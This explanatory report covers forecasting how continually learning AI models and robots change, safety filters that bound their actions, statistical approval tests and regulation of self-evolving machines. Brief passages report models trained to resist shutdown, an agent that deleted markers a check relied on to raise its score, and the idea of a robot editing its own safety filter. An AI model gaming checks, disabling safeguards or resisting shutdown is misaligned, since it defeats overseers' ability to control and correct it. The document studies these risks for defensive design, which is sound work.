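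Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for regularities instead. In most of their runs, overall misalignment rose steadily as the model fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely, but misalignment varied widely from one question to the next. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards, which leaves at least half unexplained even for someone with full access to the original model.

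All these experiments used language models. A similar effect is plausible in robots, because makers often build robot policies on top of models that process images and language, as Google DeepMind did with the policies it tested in Veo. A robot trained on hurried, careless folds might also become careless with knives. The text experiments can't establish whether this would happen, but they show that a maker shouldn't test only the skill it has just trained.

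### Forecasting character from the data

If narrow data can change a model's character, it would help to know before training which data will do it. One starting point is persona vectors, a technique that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others published in 2025. Researchers instruct a model to be evil, then to be kind, and record the difference in its internal activity. This difference is a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. Developers can then check whether a set of training examples would push the model in that direction.

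In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a related method and published its forecasts alongside the results. They built sets of ordinary-looking examples that push a model towards a favourite animal, place or leader without mentioning it. They averaged the model's internal activity over the examples, added that average to its activity while it answered questions about its favourites, and used its answers as the forecast. The figures below show how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favourite.

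| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third is in the right direction but off by 76 points, and the fourth is in the wrong direction and off by almost 80. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activity and used the one that gave the best result.

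*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test so far, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Each question asks whether training a particular model on a particular set of data will make a failure such as flattery or deception significantly more common. The paper's forecaster uses an AI system to read the data and rate how strongly and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple formula combines those ratings with how often the failure appears in general and how prone the model already is to it. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on weaker models and tested it on stronger ones with new data.

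The forecaster scored 0.801 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it gave every case where the failure appeared a higher probability than every case where it didn't. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it was right 69.7% of the time. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data did much worse, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 at 51.0%. Models that forecast their own changes scored below chance, which fits OLMo's poor forecasts of its own reruns. The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, so it may not reflect how the models behave in open conversation.

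People also find it hard to predict how training will change a system. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small sets of training data that look ordinary but change a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers responded to criticism with repeated apologies. They gave 21 machine-learning researchers a selection of the datasets and asked them to pick a resulting behaviour from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the listed behaviours.

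GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored near chance on the other benchmark, scored 86% on the same datasets, but the task was different. Ye and colleagues told it that the data caused at least one behaviour on the list, and it got much of its score by answering that the trained model would resist being shut down, which two-thirds of the datasets caused. Its accuracy in identifying the behaviour that the search had aimed for was 57%, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

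(The search selected these datasets for being surprising, so ordinary data should be easier to judge. Some of the effects also failed to appear when the experimenters repeated the training.)

### Why averages are easier to forecast than new habits

On this evidence, forecasters predict a system's average performance better than the particular ways its behaviour will change. Most of the comparisons are loose, since they involve different models and measures. Cheng and colleagues provide the cleanest one because they forecast both the average and the single tests from the same training runs, and the average was steadier. In the work of Chen and colleagues, the amount of misbehaviour was similarly easier to foresee than the kind. Their forecaster relied almost entirely on its rating of how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour, and that rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of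 different failures that appeared.

Part of the reason is that chance has less effect on an average over many problems. If a model solves 65% of problems, chance typically moves its score by about 1.5 percentage points on a test of 1,000 problems and by about 9 points on a test of 30. With an average, the forecaster also knows what to predict. Before 2025, a forecaster could have predicted the quality of a model's code very accurately without thinking to ask whether training it on insecure code would make it malicious.

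An average can still collapse without warning, as Khatri's unstable training methods show, but some particular changes are easy to forecast because the maker intends them. When Physical Intelligence trained its robots to stop folding shirts with the collar face down, anyone who knew the plan could have predicted the new habit. Particular changes that nobody intended are harder to forecast. A limit on the size of each update, if engineers can enforce one, restricts how far such a change can go in one night but doesn't help anyone predict what it will be.

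The easiest forecast to make about the laundry robot is that next year's version will fold a few more shirts in a hundred correctly. This is of little use to its owner when she walks past it with a hot pan and needs to know how it will move.

### Running a copy ahead of the original

*Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) proposes testing a copy of an agent that learns continuously. Its example is Alice, an AI agent that handles refunds for an online shop. Alice learns from thousands of conversations that generous gestures please customers, and gradually departs from company policy.

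Under the proposal, a monitoring program tracks Alice's decisions. When it detects signs of drift, it starts a mirrored copy of her in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates the real one but where mistakes have no consequences. The copy then receives unusual or extreme refund requests. If it handles them badly, the company can remind Alice of the policy, retrain her or bring in a person, while she keeps working.

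Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Biswas and colleagues present it as a concept and suggest simulations that could measure how accurately it predicts drift.

Research on language models gives some support to the monitoring half. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked four models along seven internal directions related to alignment during training. Across 468 saved versions, the monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Harmless training could also move a model a long way, but the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous training. The monitors may need recalibrating for other training set-ups, and they detect changes that have already happened rather than forecast them.

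Testing a copy of the agent on difficult cases in a sandbox shows only how the agent would act with what it has learned so far. To forecast next month's behaviour, the copy would have to keep learning in the sandbox from invented experiences, faster than the original learns from real ones. A single copy would be a poor guide because, by chance, its experiences would differ from the original's. A thousand copies, each with different experiences, would at least show how much the agent's future behaviour depends on chance.

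For the hallway robot, about half of the copies might settle on the left and half on the right, but the maker would at least learn how long settling takes. The simulated staff would have to change their habits about as fast as real people do, and the maker could learn that speed only by watching people in real corridors.

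## Guaranteeing outputs without predicting them

When the owner of the laundry robot walks past with a hot pan, she doesn't need to know how its arm will move if she can be sure that it will stay at least half a metre away from her. Someone may be able to guarantee that distance even if nobody can predict the movement.

Anyone who guarantees a particular output, such as that the robot will start with the left sleeve, has to know what the policy will do. They don't need to know this to guarantee that every output stays within a limit. For example, a step that caps speed commands before they reach the motors can keep the arm from ever moving faster than 0.25 metres per second, even if the policy chooses its speeds at random.

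In symbols, the policy proposes an action a in situation s, and a safety filter F turns it into F(a, s). The limit holds if

F(a, s) ∈ P(s) for every action a and every situation s

where P(s) is the set of permitted actions. The policy doesn't appear in this condition, so a change to its weights can't break the guarantee by itself. But the condition also says nothing about where the arm will go within the limit, and a robot that never moves satisfies almost any limit. Whether a filter is useful depends on how much work it still lets the robot do and on what its designers have to assume.

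### Shields

A shield assigns a set of permitted actions to every situation. As defined in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it keeps the policy's chosen action if it is in the set and replaces it otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues.

The shield has to look ahead as well as block actions that would break the limit immediately, because a robot can reach a position where no action is safe. Suppose a delivery robot works on a polished landing above a staircase. It moves one floor tile at a time, and each step has a 0.5% chance of sliding it one tile too far. The procedure in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would work as follows here.

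1. Engineers build a model that lists the situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result.
2. They state the limit, which is that the robot never goes over the edge.
3. A program calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability that the robot will ever break the limit if it takes this action and then behaves as safely as it can. With one free tile between the robot and the edge, a step forward has a risk of 0.5%, because a slide would carry it over.
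4. While the robot works, the shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, and the policy picks from the rest.

A threshold of 1% allows that step forward and a threshold of 0.1% blocks it, so the stricter shield keeps the robot one tile further from the stairs. But a threshold for each action doesn't cap the total risk. If the robot takes the step 200 times, with a 0.5% chance of falling each time, the chance of at least one fall is about 63%.

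The calculation also needs the right probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this requirement "seldom met in practice". Their shield instead works with a set of possible probabilities. If engineers know only that the chance of a slide is between 0.2% and 2%, the shield has to keep the robot safe for every value in that range. They prove that the shield permits all policies that are safe in this sense and no others.

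A robot arm has too many possible positions to list, so *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) checks only those near the arm's current position. The program samples 1,024 nearby positions, tests each for collisions in a simulation, and cuts away the parts of the region where it finds them. It repeats this until a statistical test passes. The settings are meant to give 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the remaining region is in collision. If the policy proposes a movement that would leave the region, a filter shortens the movement but keeps its direction. If the test doesn't pass in time, a fallback moves the arm towards the middle of the region.

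Beaudin and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm by putting an obstacle in the path of a policy that had learned its task without one. The arm hit the obstacle in all 25 runs without the filter and touched nothing in 25 runs with it. The success rate was 44% with the filter and 52% without, a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small, but successful runs took 97 seconds with the filter and 54 without. Some runs with the filter failed because the arm kept moving back and forth as the policy pushed it towards the obstacle and the fallback pushed it away.

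A person also steered the arm and tried to make it hit things. The filter kept the arm clear of them, even though the program had no way to predict what the person would do.

The 2% figure describes the whole region, and it applies to single movements only if the policy is no more likely to choose the bad 2% than any other part. Beaudin and colleagues find this assumption reasonable because their measured collision rate was far below 2%. It is less reasonable for a robot that keeps learning, because if a shortcut through the uncleared part of the region saves time, reinforcement learning will make the robot choose it more often.

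### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of permitted actions with one number, h, that measures how much room is left before the robot breaks the limit. If the arm must stay half a metre from a person, h can be the current distance minus 0.5. The limit holds as long as h is zero or more, and the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

The left side is the rate at which h is changing, and γ is a positive constant chosen by the designers. The inequality lets the robot approach the limit, but more slowly as its remaining room shrinks. With γ = 2 per second, an arm with 1 metre of room may approach at up to 2 metres per second, an arm with 10 centimetres at up to 0.2, and an arm with none may not approach at all. h therefore never falls below its starting value times e^(−γt), so it stays positive if it starts positive.

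Many times a second, the filter searches the commands that satisfy the inequality for the one closest to the policy's proposal. Usually the proposal itself satisfies the inequality and goes through unchanged.

The proof is valid only if a suitable command always exists. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, criticizes many papers for assuming this instead of showing it. A real robot can't change its speed instantly. If its maximum deceleration is u, it needs a distance of v²/(2u) to stop from speed v. With a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and 10 centimetres of room, it can stop in time only from 0.63 metres per second or less. At 1 metre per second, it will break the limit whatever the filter commands. Kim gives the example of a robot that reaches a wall at the speed of light. A theorem that merely assumes a safe controller exists would count this robot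 as safe.

Kim adds that in many published demonstrations the arm is modelled as if it could stop instantly, so a simple distance check would have worked just as well.

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, used a barrier where contact is part of the task. Their robot takes small objects, such as screws, from a person's palm, with a policy that it learned by reinforcement learning. The barrier caps the kinetic energy of the moving parts:

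½ · 0.93 kg · v² ≤ 0.30 J

The gripper therefore can't exceed about 0.80 metres per second. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter reduces the speed but keeps the direction. Mulkana and colleagues describe the filter's correctness as "provable independently of policy". In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons; the limit was 50 newtons.

The energy proof uses a fixed mass of 0.93 kilograms. A screw adds almost nothing to that. But if the same robot learned to take 1-kilogram tools, the filter would still allow 0.80 metres per second, and the energy could reach about 0.62 joules, twice the cap.

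A filter can also let a robot work much faster than a cruder safeguard would. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds a barrier from the distance rules in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. It compares three controllers over 15,000 simulated seconds in which a robot moves objects beside a person.

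| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional module that slows or stops the robot on its path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, with limited freedom to leave the path | 789 | 93% |
| Barrier function, with no limit on leaving the path | 994 | 63% |

A guarantee that a robot will stay within limits can make it less predictable. The fastest controller often swung the arm off its route and into the person's workspace. Although its filter enforced a distance rule throughout, someone working beside the arm would have found its movements harder to anticipate than under the slow controller. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes how a filter can also make a robot circle endlessly or stop where its original controller would never have stopped.

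In Parma's tests on a real arm, a person who moved quickly towards the arm sometimes got closer than the limit while it was still approaching, because it couldn't reverse in time. The program that computes each command also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and the arm then repeated its previous command. The method's guarantee covers only people whose movements stay within the prediction, though Parma and colleagues conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety".

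### Switching to a backup controller

Another kind of filter, called the Simplex architecture, leaves the policy's commands alone until they become dangerous, then switches to a simpler controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a capable controller that is not fully trusted, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers and to update software on running systems, so it suits a policy that keeps changing.

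The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still maintain safety. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) explain how to ensure this for a robot arm. Their program runs the same four steps in every control cycle.

1. It takes the next short piece of the movement that the policy wants and adds a complete braking manoeuvre to the end.
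2. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this combined movement, and all the space that any part of a nearby person could reach in the same time.
3. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the short piece and the program starts again.
4. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last combined movement that passed.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. From then on it never moves without a stop that the program has already checked, so by induction it stays safe for as long as it runs. The check covers a fraction of a second of motion and doesn't ask why the policy wants it. (The newer version in the same paper also allows contact, if the arm would be moving too gently to injure that part of the body.)

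All this depends on a working backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes that a rule for switching safely is only as good as engineers' knowledge of which states the backup can recover from. A brake can be the backup for an arm bolted to a table, but not for a humanoid robot, which falls over when it loses power.

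In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Siemens with a small humanoid that moved cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain and an emergency button could each trigger a stop, and engineers can certify both by established methods. But the stop itself was a command to the robot's own balancing policy to stand still. Stopping took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, depending partly on whether the robot had one foot in the air, and too abrupt a halt could make it fall. The team also cut communication with the robot in 12 trials, and each time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds.

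Ding and colleagues could measure these times but not certify them. If a maker retrained the balancing policy, even the measurements would be out of date, because the retraining would have changed the backup.

### Brakes that get worse

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a corridor at 1 metre per second while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that the relevant standard prescribes for such calculations. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops 0.6 seconds after its sensors detect the person. The designers want the robot to stop before the two touch. The table shows how far apart they must be when the robot begins to respond, first with these brakes and then with brakes half as strong.

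| Distance covered | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot, while reacting | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot, while braking | 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 m | 1² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.50 m |
| Person, until the robot stops | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m | 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 m |
| Separation needed | 1.31 m | 2.36 m |

Most of the distance is the person's. When the braking time doubles, she has much longer to walk into the robot. (Real installations add a margin for errors in sensing. Parma and colleagues used 0.25 metres.)

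The maker installs a filter that triggers a stop when the person is 1.31 metres away, and proves that it works. The robot then keeps learning. Because it earns reward for each parcel it delivers, it learns to carry more at once, and with a full load its brakes are only half as effective. The filter still triggers the stop at 1.31 metres, but about 0.54 seconds later the robot reaches the person, still moving at 0.56 metres per second.

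The maker would have had no warning. The filter's calculation still uses 2 metres per second squared, so every check passes and, according to the log, the robot always stopped on time. Most people step aside for a loaded robot, so months might go by without a collision. The engineers could reread the proof and find no mistake, because the error is in a number that was correct when they wrote it down.

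A maker who knows about the loads can fix this easily. It could always assume the weaker brakes and start every stop at 2.36 metres of separation, though the robot would then halt more often than necessary when empty. Alternatively, it could have the robot weigh its load and adjust its speed. With the weaker brakes and 1.31 metres of separation, the robot can still stop in time from 0.58 metres per second.

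*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield meant to make such corrections automatically. The shield estimates hidden properties, such as friction, from the robot's recent movements and uses these estimates to forecast the danger of each action. In simulation, it balanced safety and reward better than the methods it was compared with. But the proof concerns the average rate of harm, which is a weaker guarantee than one about every moment. And when the robot has just picked up a new load, the shield has no movements with that load to learn from.

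### What a filter's guarantee assumes

The brakes are part of the filter's model, which is only one of the things that have to be right.

| Assumption | If the robot keeps learning | If it can also rewrite its software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model matches the robot and its surroundings | New habits, such as heavier loads, take the robot outside the model | It can change the motor control that the model describes |
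| The sensors locate people accurately enough | It may learn postures in which its arm blocks its own camera | It can replace the program that finds people in the image |
| Every check finishes on time | Training may compete with the filter for the same processor | A longer program can delay each check |
| The stated limit prevents the harm | New behaviour can do harm within the old limit | It can change the limit |
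| The learner can't alter the filter | This holds if training changes only the policy's weights | This fails unless something beyond the robot's reach enforces it |

Good papers state these assumptions as numbers. Thumm and colleagues assume known maximums for the error and delay in measuring a person's position and for the arm's error in following commands. They also assume that the person never approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. Someone who runs at 3 metres per second would need 2.15 metres of separation in the corridor, even with good brakes. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the required separation, because the robot and person approach each other at 2.6 metres per second.

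Sensing causes problems even when nothing is broken. A robot in an unfamiliar building can account only for the obstacles it has detected so far. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), each new observation replaces the barrier function, and the safe region can shrink suddenly. When a door opens, a robot that was safe by its own calculation a moment ago may be outside the new region.

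A limit can also be wrong from the start. ISO 10218 treats any contact as safe at a reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second, the example used above. Thumm and colleagues point out that a heavy robot can exceed the standard's force thresholds at that speed. The robot could therefore hurt someone even if a filter enforced the limit perfectly.

Some newer shields learn their own models. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* keeps adjusting to new data, and the guarantees of *ProSh* (2025) depend on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future risk. Such shields can adapt as the robot changes, which would help with the brakes. But the maker then has to trust a second learning system, which may be least accurate just after a change, when accuracy matters most.

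If the filter replaces an action the policy proposed, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that the robot should learn from the action it carried out. Otherwise the policy gets credit for a dangerous action the robot never took, and proposes it more often.

Self-modification most threatens the last assumption in the table. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments raised its score by deleting the markers that a check relied on, and a robot that can edit its filter could similarly disable it to gain speed. Training a robot to be careful doesn't solve this. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that safety inside the model provides no "non-bypassable runtime boundary" between a decision and a movement. The filter has to run where the robot's programs can't change it, such as on a separate processor wired between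 the main computer and the motors.

Physical limits are harder to edit, because changing a robot's code can't make a weak motor stronger. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend light limbs, smooth shapes and flexible joints, which reduce the force of an impact even when the software fails. But the robot can still pick up something heavy or sharp, and the guarantee provided by its light limbs doesn't cover what it holds.

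### Harms that no simple limit captures

A filter needs a limit that it can check from measurements, such as a distance, speed or force. Many harms can't be defined by such a limit. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring from a kettle. The tilt, flow and path of the movement are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Engineers can handle some of these cases by making the limit conditional, for example by forbidding the robot to pour while a hand is within 20 centimetres of the stream. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the program that recognises hands in steam and poor light, and that program is usually a neural network.

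In other cases, better sensors wouldn't be enough. *open questions in physical ai safety*, a forum post that maps unsolved problems, points out that someone who gives heart massage may break the patient's ribs and be right to do so. In other circumstances the same force would be an assault, and a force limit strict enough to prevent the assault would also prevent the heart massage. The two acts differ in their purpose and in what would have happened without them, which cameras and force sensors don't measure.

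The post distinguishes three kinds of safety: action safety, such as not colliding with people; decision safety, which is whether an action was right in its context; and human-centred safety, which is whether the robot stays predictable and trustworthy to people over time. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* uses the same three categories. The care robot that pushes a chair across the room without warning could stay within every limit on force and distance and still frighten its user.

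The post goes too far when it calls action safety a solved problem. Ding's humanoid has no certifiable stop, and Parma's arm broke its distance limit when people moved fast. But the post is right that a collision filter doesn't determine whether the robot should be pouring at all. It also notes that stopping, the usual fallback, can do harm. For example, a robot that freezes while tilting a hot kettle keeps pouring.

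Someone also has to think of each limit. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) reports that a safety layer worked on several kinds of robot policy with little loss of performance, but says that writing down every constraint a task needs can be demanding. It suggests that models that process images and language could draft the constraints. The proof would then show that the robot obeys the limits the model wrote, but not that those limits are the right ones.

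Any such list goes out of date when a robot keeps learning. The laundry robot's maker wrote its limits for a machine that folds. If the robot learns to iron, its speed and distance limits still apply, but none of them covers heat.

### Passing a test before taking over

A test can cover harms that nobody can write a limit for, as long as people recognise the harm when they see it. For example, the maker can hand a new version of the robot a kettle of cold water a few hundred times, with a dummy hand on the table, and count the spills.

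In 2019 Thomas and colleagues published the best-known scheme for turning such counts into a guarantee. They call the programs that follow it Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Their preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), traces the idea to their earlier work on digital marketing, which required high confidence that a new policy would earn at least a set amount. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the procedure, which could work as follows for a robot that hands things to people.

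1. The maker defines the harm and the highest rate it will accept, for instance that people judge no more than 1% of handovers to be rough. It also chooses δ, the acceptable chance of wrongly approving a version, here 5%.
2. It divides its data into two parts.
3. It uses the first part to train and choose a candidate.
4. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's rate of rough handovers, by a method that gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time.
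5. The candidate takes over only if the bound is no higher than 1%. Otherwise the old version stays.

The second part has to be separate because the maker chose the candidate for doing well on the first. With no rough handovers in 299 trials, the bound is 1% and the candidate passes. If there is one rough handover, the maker needs 473 trials to reach the same bound.

The 5% means that a version that is too rough has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the robot is rough on one day in twenty. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) makes the related point that calling a policy safe in this sense is a statement about what the data justify believing, not about the policy itself.

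Later papers have extended the scheme to language models (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*) and to agents that have to work in teams (*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, 2025). *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a policy it produced but can't constrain one that somebody else has already trained.

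For rare harms the number of trials grows quickly. Suppose a new version completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and at any higher rate it would be smaller still. The maker can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n clean trials put the rate below roughly 3 ÷ n, so ruling out one failure in a million takes about three million trials.

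Even 0.1% may not be good enough. If 10,000 robots each hand over 20 objects a day, that rate allows 200 failures a day.

The trials must also be independent. If Beaudin's 25 runs without a collision were independent, they put the collision rate below about 11%. Mulkana's 360 gentle handovers would put the rate of forceful ones below about 0.8% if they were independent, but they came from only 12 people, and someone who holds her hand in an unusual way will do so in all 30 of her trials. Counted by person, the result is 12 people without a forceful handover, so up to about 22% of people could still get one in a similar session.

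A clean test record applies only to the version tested. Even a small update requires a new test, because a small change to the policy can make a rare dangerous movement many times more likely. At one trial a minute, 3,000 trials take one robot 50 hours, so a maker who wants to approve a new version every night needs seven robots running trials for eight hours. Each new test also gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck, as with repeated tests of self-edits.

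A robot with a test gate can therefore learn in the background, but it has to act on a frozen policy, not its latest weights, until the next version passes the tests. If the robot can rewrite its own software, the gate needs the same protection as the filter.

The test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. If the maker ran all 3,000 trials in a dry laboratory with empty trays, the result is little evidence of how the robot will perform on wet floors with full trays. Kim warns that a system can succeed a million times and fail on the next run if nobody has proved that it stays within its limit. Such a proof covers untested situations, but only while its assumptions hold.

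Tests can check those assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using tests before release to set the thresholds for a monitor that runs during use. The delivery robot could also test its braking after release, by stopping once on an empty stretch of corridor whenever it picks up a new load. If it took half a metre to stop instead of a quarter, the filter could start the next stop at 2.36 metres.

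## How regulators treat machines that change after approval

An official approval covers only the version that the assessor examined, and the robot may behave differently a year later. Regulators can forbid the robot to learn while in use, approve a range of changes in advance, or assess each new version as a new product. Most laws combine these strategies, and each involves a trade-off.

### Forbidding learning in use

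European aviation guidance is the strictest. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, on software that assists pilots and air traffic controllers or works alongside them. The paper covers only models that finish learning before approval. An airline can get a better model only if the new model is also frozen and goes through approval again.

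If the software doesn't change after approval, pilots can rely on what they know about it, and its test results still describe the version in use. But the software can't adapt when conditions change, so its performance may decline, as in the rusting-pendulum experiment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It allows a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to learn, but the machine must stay within the task and movement space its designers have defined. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, such as an automatic stop when a person comes too close. Neither the operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time.

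The rules on outside assessment treat a robot's safety functions separately from the rest of what it learns, much as some designs put a learning policy behind a fixed safety filter. According to a summary by the European Parliament, six categories of product need third-party assessment. Two involve learning: safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with such safety systems built in. If a delivery robot learns its routes but stops for people by a fixed rule, neither category covers it. If its maker replaces the fixed rule with a network that keeps learning when to stop, an outside body has to assess that network, but not the rest of the robot. It is less clear whether a safety network that the maker trained once and then froze needs outside assessment, because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving".

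These rules are hard to apply to the delivery robot whose brakes grew less effective as it learned to carry heavier loads, because it changed no safety setting. However, the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution. An assessor could reasonably ask what a robot rewarded for each parcel will learn to do, but the rule helps only if someone thinks to ask.

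The regulation also contains a requirement close to Iden's definition of transparency. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". Operators are people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so the requirement doesn't cover a visitor who meets the robot in a corridor. The owner of the laundry robot may not benefit either, because the regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment.

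### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer seek approval for a product and its future changes at the same time. Congress provided the legal basis in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI software in December 2024. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a change stays within the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

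The FDA gave an example in a 2019 discussion paper that preceded the current rules. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the new version does this and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it. If retraining also enabled the software to predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new review before selling it for that purpose, because the plan covered only better detection.

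A plan of this kind requires prediction across updates, since the manufacturer has to commit to it before retraining. The manufacturer can make that prediction because the plan concerns average performance, which is relatively easy to forecast. The nurses may still be surprised, because even if both versions catch 95 of every 100 emergencies, the five the new version misses could all be ones the old version would have caught.

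Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. Normally, a "substantial modification" triggers a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. But if a system continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications when the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

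Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any loops that remain. A recruitment system could enter such a loop if it learned only from the careers of people it had selected, because it would have no data on how well the rejected applicants might have done.

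How specific the provider has to be is an open question. "The robot will learn to fold faster" is so broad that the owner would learn almost nothing from its approval, but a list of exact movements would rule out most learning. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can make a strategic choice to define the first assessment broadly so that they need fewer reassessments later.

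CERRE also describes a hospital where a change within the approved range can cause problems in another system. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the ward system's maker validated that system on the old scores, so its alarms may get worse even though it hasn't changed. Regulators who approve changes in advance therefore don't know which permitted change will happen or how other systems will respond to it.

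### Assessing each version again

The AI Act treats some systems as new when they change in ways that were not approved in advance. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system should undergo a new conformity assessment if its intended purpose changes or if another change, such as a different software architecture, may affect whether it meets the requirements.

CERRE's recruitment example shows how hard it can be to tell routine maintenance from a change that alters a system's risks. A company might retrain its screening software on the latest twelve months of applications, the same kind of data as before, and its accuracy might shift slightly between demographic groups. The company might instead adjust the scoring weights through a menu the vendor provided, which alters the ranking without new code or training. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with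 a newer one.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a robot starts with 99% gentle handovers and each night's update lowers the share by 0.05 percentage points. No single update looks significant, but after 200 nights the share is 89%. To detect the decline, an assessor has to compare each version with the one originally assessed, not just with the previous one.

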